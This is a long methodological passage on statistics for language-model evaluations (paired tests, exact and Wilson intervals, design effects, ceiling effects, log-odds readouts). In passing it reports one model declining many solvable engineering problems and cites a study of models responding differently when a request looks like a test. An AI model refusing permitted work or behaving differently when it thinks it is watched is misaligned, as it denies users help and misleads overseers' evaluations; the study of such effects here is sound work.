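A statistical model can also account for differences between items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, uses generalised linear mixed models. For binary answers, such a model typically expresses each answer's log-odds as a condition effect plus an item effect, so it estimates how difficult each item is. Like pairing, it can't recover information missing from saturated answers.

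### Discordant pairs

With two response categories and one answer per item in each condition, a paired comparison depends on two counts of discordant pairs. Let b be the number of items where the model refuses under the first condition and complies under the second, and c the number where the reverse happens. The refusal rates differ by (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of items. Items where the model did the same thing both times cancel out.

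McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies it in the form

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

which is significant at the 5% level above 3.84. When there are few discordant pairs, an exact version is better. If the conditions do not differ, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Five pairs that all go the same way give a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, and six give 3.1%. An experiment with fewer than six discordant pairs therefore can't reach significance at the 5% level with this test. Chandrahas's software uses the exact version below 25 discordant pairs and the χ² version above.

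Even six discordant pairs can be hard to get near the ceiling. Suppose an experimenter tests 100 items and the log-odds drop by one unit. The experimenter can expect between 23 and 50 discordant pairs if the starting rate is 50%, but only about 2 to 4 if it is 99%. The lower figures apply if no item changes against the trend, and the higher ones if all items have the same p and the two answers to an item are independent draws.

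In the first of these cases, the exact test needs about 33 items at 50%, 105 at 95% and 470 at 99%. These are roughly half the numbers in the table, so the number of items needed still rises steeply towards the ceiling. If the two answers are independent draws and the items are all alike, pairing hardly reduces that number.

*RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini on questions for which the prompt supplied complete, incomplete, conflicting or no background information. With complete information in English, both models answered all 28 questions correctly, which left no discordant pairs to test. In German with incomplete information, the accuracies differed by 14.3 points, with a p-value of 0.39. These figures are consistent with 12 discordant pairs, split 8 to 4. Twelve pairs are enough to detect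 a strongly one-sided difference, but this split is too even to rule out chance.

### Miller's advice on planning

Miller makes five recommendations:

1. Calculate standard errors using the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed.
2. Use clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups.
3. Reduce random variation by sampling several answers per question, or by reading the token probabilities when the model answers without reasoning first.
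4. Compare models through paired differences.
5. Check before the experiment whether it has enough questions to detect the effect of interest.

For the last of these, Miller gives a formula for paired designs:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² · ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B ) / δ²

Here δ is the minimum detectable difference and ω² is the variance, across items, of the difference between expected scores. For each condition, σ² is the average variance between repeated answers to the same item, and K is the number of answers per item. If repeated answers don't vary and δ is 3 points, Miller's ω² of 1/9 gives 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The corrected value of 1/12 gives about 730. Collecting more answers per question can also help. In another of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable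 difference from 12.9 points to 6.8 when ω² is corrected to 1/12.

Near a ceiling, the main difficulty is choosing δ, because the formula takes it in percentage points. A drop of one log-odds unit from 99% is a δ of 1.7 points, so a test designed to detect 3 points would probably miss it. The variances also have to come from data with a similar baseline. The variance of 1/12 comes from scores spread evenly over the whole scale, and saturated items would have a much smaller variance.

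Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers less variable. Suppose a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items of a true/false test. The variance between items is then 1/12. At temperature 0, these probabilities round to 0 or 1, and the variance triples to 1/4. Averaging repeated answers can't reduce this variance, though it could have reduced the noise that temperature 0 removes. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the probabilities are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1.

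The figures in the sample-size table also assume that the items are independent. If the items come in groups of m, for example paraphrases of one scenario, the number needed grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well this formula predicts the spread of real evaluation scores. One dataset was GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of a school maths problem from one template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score of a small maths model had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. In pilot data, Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74. At that value, an experiment that needs 220 independent items would need about 1,700 if they came in groups of ten.

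Other groupings increase the required sample size much less. For programming tasks from the same software repository, Qiu estimated ρ at 0.037, which would raise the 220 to only about 290. The simple formula also underpredicted the increase in the standard deviation on GSM-Symbolic by 13 to 21%, mainly because the comparison sample had used up much of a limited pool of templates. When Qiu included the actual sampling plan, the prediction was within a few percent for a typical split of the data. These values of ρ describe scores in a single condition. A paired experiment needs the correlation between differences, which can be lower because a template's difficulty partly cancels out.

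### Why the usual standard error is zero at 100%

The usual standard error of a single rate is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate. If a model refuses 20 of 20 requests, p̂ is 1, the standard error is zero, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%. The interval would be the same for 3 refusals out of 3 or 3,000 out of 3,000. With 19 refusals out of 20, the interval runs from 85.4% to an impossible 104.6%.

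Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both problems in real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, doesn't help when all 20 answers are identical, because every resample is identical too.

The exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. If k of n answers fall in the category, its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would occur with probability α/2, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would. When all n answers are the same, the lower limit solves θⁿ = α/2, so the 95% interval is

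0.025^(1/n) to 1

For 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 83.2% to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this interval as guaranteed to have the stated coverage but conservative, meaning it is often wider than necessary.

If only the lower limit matters, the whole 5% can go on that side, and the limit becomes 0.05^(1/n), or 86.1% for 20 answers. The earlier figure of 299 identical answers for a rate above 99% also comes from this one-sided limit. Because ln(0.05) is about −3, the limit is roughly 1 − 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

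The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error at each candidate rate θ instead of at the observed rate. It contains every θ for which

|p̂ − θ| ≤ z · √( θ(1 − θ)/n )

Solving for θ gives

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

When all n answers are the same, the lower limit of the Wilson interval simplifies to n/(n + z²), or n/(n + 3.84) at 95% confidence. In *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025), a model answered all seven questions on anomaly detection correctly, and the interval ran from 64.6% to 100%.

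The table shows the lower limit at 95% confidence when all n answers are the same.

| Identical answers | Usual interval | Exact, two-sided | Wilson | Exact, one-sided | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 69.2% | 72.2% | 74.1% | 70.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 86.1% | 85.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 300 | 100% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

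### Whether a few hundred items are enough

Bowyer and colleagues argue that researchers should not base error bars on the central limit theorem when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions, drawing the true accuracy evenly from 0 to 1, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. At 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the theorem contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short, while the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval came close to 95%. The comparison favours the Bayesian interval, which assumes the same even spread of accuracies that the simulation used, but the Wilson interval performed well without that assumption.

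The 92.5% coverage is an average over all true rates, and the usual interval does much worse near the ceiling. The table shows how often each 95% interval contains a true rate of 99%, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Items | Usual interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 92% | 98% |
| 300 | 80% | 97% | 99% |

With 100 items, all answers are the same 37% of the time, and the usual interval then has no width. Even with 300 items, its coverage is far below 95%. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't name a sample size above which the central limit theorem is safe, because that size depends on the context. A high baseline raises it. Miller's recommendation to use the theorem assumes a large number of questions, which can mean thousands when answers are saturated. The Wilson interval is as easy to calculate and works at any of these sizes, so there is little reason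 to use the usual one.

The choice of method is less settled for paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared this method with several alternatives in simulations with 15 to 100 items, including some close to the ceiling. Arawjo preferred an interval by Bonett and Price, because its coverage never fell below 90% and it was better than the Bayesian method in the worst cases. None of the bootstrap intervals reached 95% coverage for paired binary answers, even with 100 items. For significance tests, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. With it, five discordant pairs in the same direction are enough for significance at the 5% level.

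The Bonett–Price interval adds one to each of the two discordant counts, so it keeps some width even when both are zero. With u = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and v = (c + 1)/(n + 2), the 95% interval is

(u − v) ± 1.96 · √( [u + v − (u − v)²] / (n + 2) )

*RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* reported a difference of 0, with an interval from 0 to 0, when Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both answered all 28 questions correctly. The paper attributes this interval to a method by Newcombe, but the usual version of that method gives an interval of about 12 percentage points either side of 0 for these counts, and the Bonett–Price method gives about 9.

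## A category that is both at the ceiling and too small

Studies often sort items by theme and analyse each theme separately, which can leave some categories with only a handful of items. In a hypothetical study, a model answers yes/no questions under two prompt wordings. Five categories have 40 items each, and in all five the share of "yes" falls from 60% under the first wording to 40% under the second. A sixth category has eight items, and the model answers "yes" to all eight under both wordings. The sixth category has no visible room for the share of "yes" to rise and too few items, and each problem would need a different remedy.

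### What eight identical answers can show

The exact 95% interval for 8 out of 8 runs from 63% to 100%. How many answers would have to change for a test to reach significance depends on whether the two conditions use the same items.

If the same eight items serve both conditions, the exact McNemar test applies, and its minimum of six discordant pairs means that six of the eight answers would have to change from "yes" to "no". If each condition has its own eight items, Fisher's exact test applies. Suppose the first wording produces eight "yes" answers and the second produces three "yes" and five "no". If the wording made no difference, the five "no" answers could be any five of the sixteen, and the chance that all of them belong to the second wording would be

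C(8,5) / C(16,5) = 56 / 4,368 = 1.3%

or 2.6% for a two-sided test.

| | Same eight items (McNemar) | Separate items (Fisher) |
|---|---|---|
| "No" answers needed under the second wording | 6 (p = 0.031) | 5 (p = 0.026) |
| p-value with one fewer | 0.063 | 0.077 |
| Chance of detecting a fall from 100% to 50% | 14% | 36% |
| Fall detected 80% of the time | 100% to about 20% | 100% to about 30% |

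If the true rate under the second wording is 50%, the chance that at least six of eight answers are "no" is 14% (37 of 256 equally likely sequences of answers), and the chance that at least five are "no" is 36% (93 of 256). The study would therefore probably miss a change from a unanimous "yes" to an even split.

The paired test does worse for two reasons. Items that are all at 100% don't differ in difficulty, so pairing has no such differences to remove. The exact McNemar test is also rather conservative with so few pairs. The mid-p version that Arawjo recommends would raise the 14% to 36%.

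### Too few items or too little headroom

Other categories can have only one of these defects. The table compares the eight-item category with two such categories. The third column shows the chance that Fisher's test, with separate items in each condition, detects a drop of one log-odds unit.

| Item category | 95% interval for the rate | Chance of detecting the drop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 items, 4 answered "yes" | 16% to 84% | 8% | More items |
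| 400 items, 396 answered "yes" | 97.5% to 99.7% | About 33% | Harder items |
| 8 items, all answered "yes" | 63% to 100% | Under one in a million, if the true rate is 99% | Both |

Near 50%, eight items are too few, but the 66 per condition that a drop of one unit requires are usually affordable.

The 400 items near 99% already give a precise rate and would almost certainly reveal a fall to 90%. But detecting a drop of one unit requires 1,010 items per condition. An increase is even more difficult to detect. If all 400 answers were "yes" under the second condition, the comparison with 396 would have a p-value of about 0.12. Harder items, meaning ones where the model is less certain to say "yes", would help, and a different answer format could serve the same purpose. If the 400 items were near 50%, they would be enough to detect a drop of one unit almost every time.

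For the eight items at 100%, neither replacing them nor adding more is enough alone. Eight replacements near 50% would raise the chance of detection to only 8%. Adding items of the same kind could take a thousand or ten thousand per condition, depending on whether the true rate is 99% or 99.9%, and the experimenter can't tell which from eight identical answers.

### A ceiling in the main comparison of a 2026 study

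Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, ran into both problems in one experiment. They gave models engineering problems about steel beams under load and spinning turbine disks. Half of the problems were impossible, because the stated load would make the beam collapse or the stated speed would make the disk burst. A model counted as rejecting an impossible problem if it declined at least one of the requested quantities instead of reporting them all as solved.

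Yang and Wang tested whether models reject more impossible problems when they can mark each quantity as solved or not, rather than give one status for the whole reply. Their main comparison used 20 impossible beams and 20 impossible disks. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered both kinds, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered the beams, and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna answered the disks, which gave 80 pairs of answers. Each prompt included a reference sheet that gave the physical limit and stated whether the load or speed was above or below it.

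With this sheet, the models rejected 80 of 80 impossible problems when each quantity had its own status and 79 of 80 when the whole reply had a single status. The two formats gave different results in only one case, for a p-value of 1. Yang and Wang acknowledge that rejection rates this high left little room to measure a benefit of the format.

The experimenters had tried to prevent this. They chose models that had headroom under the ordinary prompt, where Opus 5 had rejected 1 of 20 impossible beams and 9 of 18 impossible disks. They also simulated the planned analysis, which required a gain of at least 20 points with p below 0.05, and found an 87% chance of meeting this requirement if the new format changed a quarter of the pairs from acceptance to rejection. But the reference sheet raised Opus 5's rejection rate with a single status from 47.5% to 97.5%. The rate for the three models together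 was 98.75%, so the largest possible gain was 1.25 points and no result could have met the requirement. The experimenter has to measure headroom under the baseline of the planned comparison, which here was the single status with the sheet attached.

GPT-6-Luna's unanimous rejections are also hard to interpret. With the sheet, it rejected all 20 impossible disks in both formats, but it also declined 12 or 13 of the 20 solvable ones. Its 100% rejection rate may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to decline. The other two models did not decline any solvable problems.

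Yang and Wang had also run both formats with a neutral note about formatting in place of the reference sheet, which again left room for scores to differ. Opus 5 rejected 20 of 40 impossible problems (50%) when it gave a status for each quantity and 19 of 40 (47.5%) when it gave one status. In six of the eleven discordant pairs, it rejected the problem only with separate statuses, and in the other five only with the single status. The intervals in the table use the Bonett–Price formula.

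| Opus 5 with the neutral note | Status per quantity | One status | Discordant pairs | p | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 beams | 60% | 40% | 4 to 0 | 0.125 | −2 to +39 points |
| 20 disks | 40% | 55% | 2 to 5 | 0.45 | −40 to +12 points |
| Both | 50% | 47.5% | 6 to 5 | 1 | −14 to +19 points |

The results for beams and disks are inconclusive because each group had only 20 items. If about 35% of pairs are discordant, as they were for the disks, detecting a gain of 20 points with 80% power takes roughly 65 items.

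Some of these discordant pairs may have nothing to do with the format. When Yang and Wang reran an earlier set of problems with the same prompt, Opus 5 gave a different verdict on 7 of 18 impossible disks. Its verdicts differed between the two formats on 7 of 20, about the same share. Running each item several times per format would have reduced this noise.

Two other results from the study show the threshold of six discordant pairs. On an earlier set of 20 impossible beams, Yang and Wang added two assumptions that the problem text had left unstated. Opus 5 then rejected five beams it had otherwise accepted, with no changes in the opposite direction (p = 0.0625). On the same beams, Gemini gained six rejections and lost none when they reworded the rule for when to decline (p = 0.031). Gemini failed to answer seven or eight of the beams in each version, and these counted as missed rejections.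 The threshold is the same for 20 items as for eight, but a set of 20 offers more chances to reach it.

### Why fifty answers per item are not 400 observations

Asking each of the eight items fifty times would produce 400 answers per condition. If all 400 were "yes" and the experimenter treated them as independent, the exact interval would run from 99.1% to 100%. But all 400 answers would be about the same eight items, and a ninth item might behave differently.

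The design effect, which earlier described groups of paraphrases, applies to repeated answers too. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for repeated samples from a model. Suppose that each of m answers to an item has variance p(1 − p) and that any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their sum consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

m · p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) · r · p(1 − p) = m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)r]

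The factor in square brackets is the design effect. With k items, the km answers are worth

km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For k = 8, m = 50 and r = 0.5, this is 400 / 25.5, or about 16. More repetition hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed k/r, which is also 16 here.

Measured correlations vary a good deal, but they are often high enough to matter.

- *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth 407.
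- *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and prompt, and ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even in the best case, twenty ratings would have been worth only 1.89.
- In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per underlying rule, the average correlation within a rule was 0.896. At an accuracy of 75%, taking this into account widened the 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

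A saturated category provides no estimate of the correlation r. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* defines r as the share of the total variance that lies between items. With 400 identical answers, both variances are zero and r is undefined. The experimenter has to take r from other categories or from a pilot, and that value may not hold for saturated items.

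The effective number is also only an approximation when used in a formula for rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own probability, drawn from a beta distribution. Bowyer and colleagues use the same kind of model for grouped questions. The table shows the lower end of the 95% interval for 400 "yes" answers to eight items.

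| Assumed correlation r | Effective number of answers | Lower limit from the effective number | Lower limit from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 79% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 66% | 72% |
| 1 | 8 | 63% | 63% |

The two methods differ by 11 points at r = 0.5, but changing the assumed r makes an even larger difference. The answers can't show which row applies, so reporting any one of these limits without the assumption behind it would be misleading.

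Clustered standard errors don't solve the problem either. They treat all answers to an item as one group, and they tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a conventional minimum of about 50. With eight unanimous items, the clustered standard errors are zero, and Chandrahas's software, which resamples whole items, produces an interval of zero width.

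*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows how much repeated sampling of the same items can affect a p-value. It compared how models responded when the same request appeared as a test, as real use or in neutral form. One sensitivity check used only the seven items whose versions matched most strictly. Running each item under 14 sampling set-ups gave 98 sets of answers, and a Wilcoxon test on these produced a p-value of 0.001 for one of the refusal comparisons. If the seven items were the units, the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016. The paper acknowledges that the check treats the set-ups as independent and so overstates the evidence. Its main analysis used all 20 items as units and gave a p-value of 0.007.

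The same problem is easier to overlook when the repetition comes from resampling the data. In *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?*, Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues (2026) had models judge which words in 16 picture descriptions conveyed relevant information. They divided the descriptions at random five times, each time keeping 11 for evaluation, and pooled the words from all five rounds in McNemar tests, so each description appeared in the pooled data 3.4 times on average. They write that pooling increases statistical power, but much of the apparent gain comes from counting the same words again. The repetition did little harm here, because no difference between the three usable models survived correction for multiple comparisons.

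Repetition is still useful for learning about the eight items themselves. An item that got a "yes" the first time may turn out to get one only 70% of the time, which leaves more headroom than the first answer suggested.

### Three conclusions the category does not support

In the sixth category, the Bonett–Price interval for the difference runs from about −28 to +28 points, so the data are compatible with the wording having no effect or a large effect in either direction.

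The results also don't show that the effect is confined to the other five categories. Those fell by 20 points and this one did not move, but a fall of 20 points lies within that interval, so this category may have changed as much as the others. If the wording shifted the log-odds equally in every category, the change in the sixth would be even harder to see. A fall from 60% to 40% is a drop of 0.81 log-odds units, and the same drop from 99% leads to 97.8%. At that rate the model would still answer "yes" to all eight items 84% of the time. Establishing that the effects differ requires a direct test of the difference, even when the result is significant in some categories and not in another.

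Calling the category robust is a stronger claim than finding no effect, because it implies that the model would keep answering "yes" under changes that affect its answers in other categories. If the true rate of "yes" answers under the second wording were 80%, all eight answers would still be "yes" about one time in six. Small categories are also unanimous fairly often by chance. If the model said "yes" to 90% of questions in every category, a category of eight would be unanimous under a given wording 43% of the time.

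The case for robustness is weaker still if the items resemble each other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that safety benchmarks often produce many prompts from a modest number of templates, and that even a correlation of 0.1 within groups of ten nearly halves the effective number of prompts. If the eight items were four paraphrases of each of two scenarios, with a correlation of 0.5 within each scenario, they would be equivalent to about three independent items.

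### Merging, pooling, dropping or reporting

Merging the sixth category with the other five produces a larger sample but reveals almost nothing about the sixth. The merged rate falls by 19.2 points, from 61.5% to 42.3%, with no change in the sixth category. If all eight of its items had changed to "no", the merged rate would have fallen by 23.1 points, which is less than four points more.

Merging can also combine effects that go in opposite directions. In Yang and Wang's experiment with the neutral note, the separate statuses were 20 points ahead on beams and 15 points behind on disks, for a combined gain of 2.5 points. Both differences may be real, or both may be chance. Fisher's test on the discordant pairs (4 to 0 on beams, 2 to 5 on disks) gives a p-value of 0.06, which is too weak to decide between these explanations. Merging makes most sense when the experimenter decides on it before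 seeing the results and does so because the items measure the same thing. If two small categories are both at the ceiling, merging them adds items but leaves no more room for improvement.

Partial pooling is a compromise between analysing each category alone and merging them all. A hierarchical model assumes that the effects in the categories come from a common distribution, and pulls each category's estimate towards the average. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) used a related method, empirical Bayes, to estimate a model's accuracy on topics with few questions. For example, its accuracy on questions about sports can help to estimate its accuracy on questions about running. In the simplest version, a category's estimated effect is

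w · (its own estimate) + (1 − w) · (the average effect)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across categories and s is the standard error of the category's own estimate.

In the invented study, the average effect is −0.81 on the log-odds scale. The sixth category has no finite log-odds, but a common workaround is to add half an answer to each count. This gives an estimated effect of 0 with a standard error of about 2.06. If τ is 0.3, the category's weight w is 2% and the pooled estimate is −0.79, with a 95% interval from about −1.38 to −0.21. The interval is this wide even if the experimenter treats the average and τ as known exactly.

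The other categories supply 98% of this estimate, and the width of its interval depends almost entirely on τ, so it isn't clear evidence of an effect in the sixth category, where no answer changed. The estimate is a reasonable prediction if the sixth category resembles the others, but it can't be used as evidence of that resemblance. With eight items near 50%, the standard error would be about 1 and the category's own data would get 8% of the weight, so the estimate would still come mostly from the other categories.

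The value of τ is uncertain when there are only a few categories, so the prior can matter a great deal. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that priors may have more influence in small samples, and the small samples in its simulations had 100 to 1,000 observations per group. One precaution is to fit the model with and without pooling, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did for five laboratory tasks. That study chose the pooled version because it predicted held-out data better, but better prediction overall doesn't show that the estimate for a particular small category is right. If that estimate changes greatly between the two versions, most of it comes from the other categories.

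Dropping the category is defensible if the experimenter reports it and limits the conclusion to the remaining categories. The decision to drop a category should depend only on baseline results, preferably from pilot data. A rule that removes categories at the ceiling under both conditions removes only categories that showed no change, so it tends to exaggerate the average effect. The bias is small in the invented study, where the average fall is 20 points without the sixth category and 19.2 with it, but it could be substantial with several such categories.

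Dropping saturated results can also change which models an estimate describes. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a quarter of the combinations of model and language had an accuracy above 90%. The study removed saturated combinations in increasingly strict steps, and an interaction involving model size shrank from −0.265 to −0.188. The paper concludes that the ceiling had inflated the original estimate by roughly a quarter to a third. This is a useful sensitivity check, but strong models are saturated more often, so dropping saturated results removes more of their data. Of the 11 base models that had run both with and without reasoning, only 3 remained with the limit at 90%. Some of the shrinkage may therefore come from the change of models.

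If there is no time to collect better items, the most accurate option is to report the category as uninformative. For the invented study, this means giving the counts (8 of 8 under both wordings), the interval from 63% to 100%, and the fact that the paired test would reliably detect only a fall to about 20%. Pittman and colleagues did something similar for speakers with severe aphasia, who contributed only 11 words, on which all of the models scored at or near zero. They showed the scores but ran no significance tests and warned against interpreting them. In a summary of the invented study, it would be more accurate to report an effect in all five categories that could have shown one and no usable result for the sixth, because "an effect in five of six categories" would wrongly count the sixth as evidence against an effect.

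## Choosing an answer format that leaves room for change

The eight unanimous items in the invented study were uninformative partly because the experimenter recorded only "yes" or "no". The experimenter can use the same items to detect changes that a yes-or-no record would miss, by reading the log-odds between the labels, repeating each item to estimate a rate, asking for graded ratings, or asking a judge to rank the replies or compare them in pairs.

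### The log-odds between two labels

If the model answers with a single label and the provider exposes token probabilities, the experimenter can record

ℓ = ln P("yes") − ln P("no")

for each item instead of the sampled word, then average the change in ℓ between the conditions. One label can correspond to several tokens, such as "yes", "Yes" and "yes" after a space. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of such variants before comparing the options.

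The table shows invented log-odds for the eight items.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 6.1 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Second wording | 4.7 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Change | −1.4 | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.2 | −1.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −0.9 |

With these values, an experimenter who samples one answer per item and wording has a 92% chance of seeing sixteen "yes" answers. Yet the log-odds fall by 0.9 on average, and a paired t-test over the eight items gives a 95% interval from −1.4 to −0.4 (p = 0.004). The fall from 60% to 40% in the other five categories was 0.81 in log-odds, so the sixth category now looks compatible with the same effect, though this conclusion rests on only eight items.

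Log-odds computed from token probabilities stay finite even when all the sampled answers are the same. Averaging them over both label orders therefore avoids the loss of sensitivity that position lock causes. Even label probabilities as extreme as those in Kang's study can be informative when converted to log-odds.

The log-odds an experimenter can measure are still limited when a provider lists only the most probable tokens, because the losing label may not be on the list. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, on school maths problems, Google's instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave the most probable first token an average probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 0.0000003. With a list of 20 tokens and probabilities like these, the experimenter could not measure log-odds beyond about 15.

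### When label scores and written answers disagree

A model may start its reply with "My answer is" or with a refusal, in which case the first-token probabilities of "A" and "B" describe replies that it rarely gives. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores heavily misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models. The scores were also more sensitive to the prompt format and more biased towards particular options than the written answers were. According to the paper, the method is especially doubtful on sensitive topics, where refusals are likely, and many experiments on refusal use these topics.

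*Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found that written answers held up better than first-token scores when the prompt changed. The exception was Mistral, where the first tokens matched the written answers and both kinds of score were about equally robust. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign that first-token scores may be less robust, and the experimenter can look for one by comparing the scores with some full replies. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) mentions fixing the start of the reply and reading the probabilities after it as a possible remedy. This makes the labels more probable, but it also pushes a model to answer when it would have refused.

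A related difficulty is that a model can give one first token nearly all the probability even when the choice of token has little effect on the final answer. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B solved nearly as many maths problems when the researchers forced it to begin with one of its less probable first tokens. The base version spread its probability much more widely across first tokens, but its accuracy fell from 70% with the most probable token to 55% with the twentieth most probable.

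The choice of scoring method matters too. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, tested five methods on questions about irony, humour, deceit and other indirect uses of language:

- reading the model's free answer
- scoring the probability of each option's full text
- scoring the probability of each option's label
- asking for a rating of each option
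- comparing numerical representations of the question and the options

The four models included GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and LLaMA-2 7B. Label scores gave the most accurate results for three of them, and free answers were slightly better for the fourth. For text-davinci-002, the best method depended on the kind of question. Even scoring an option's full text involves several choices, such as whether to average the score over the option's length or correct for how probable the option is without the question. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that researchers could pick whichever method gives the result they prefer, and suggest preregistration as a safeguard.

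These 2024 studies used models that are now old, and they compared accuracy, not the effect of a condition. Some of the disagreement between methods may cancel in a comparison of two conditions, because a bias that adds the same amount to ℓ under both drops out of the difference. The bias remains if, for example, one condition makes the model more likely to begin with an explanation. It is sensible to choose the method in advance and check whether a second one gives a change in the same direction.

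### Which models expose usable probabilities

Experimenters can't obtain log-odds from many current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to stop requesting log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the family, does not support that setting, and neither does GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but a model with reasoning switched off may behave differently from the one people normally use. A user also reported, in the OpenAI developer forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that log-probabilities came back empty when the request required a fixed output structure.

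*GYROval* notes that commercial services rarely expose the probabilities of answer options. Experimenters can get these probabilities by running open-weight models locally. But if the model reasons before it answers, repeated runs are still the better choice.

### Whether a shift that changes no answers matters

Suppose a prompt lowers the log-odds of refusing from 8 to 5, but the model refuses every request in the test with or without it. Arguably, this shift doesn't matter, because users see answers rather than log-odds, and under greedy decoding they would never see a difference. Small shifts are also easy to find, since almost any edit to a prompt changes the probabilities a little. Reading those probabilities involves no sampling noise, so with enough test items even a trivial shift will be statistically significant.

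However, a shift that changes no answers in a test can still change answers in use. If the model samples its answers, a drop in the log-odds of refusal from 8 to 5 raises failures to refuse from about 335 to about 6,700 per million requests. A shift on saturated items may also reveal an influence that would change answers where the model is less certain.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) gives some support to this second argument. Hu and Frank tested, for instance, whether models assigned a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to the same sentence with "chairs", and also asked them which sentence was more grammatical. Models did better on the probability comparison, especially small models and those with less training. The probabilities can therefore contain distinctions that a model's answers don't show.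 But the study tested what models know, so it doesn't establish that a small shift in the log-odds of refusing reveals a disposition that will matter elsewhere.

The experimenter can test whether the shift in log-odds is the same for all items. If it is, and saturated items drop by 0.9 units, an item at 60% should fall to about 38%, which the experimenter can check by sampling answers to less certain items. The experimenter can also reword the prompt in irrelevant ways. If the condition shifts the log-odds no more than these rewordings do, its content probably didn't cause the shift. Without such checks, it is safer to treat a shift in log-odds only as evidence that the condition affected the model's probabilities.

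### Repeated answers to each item

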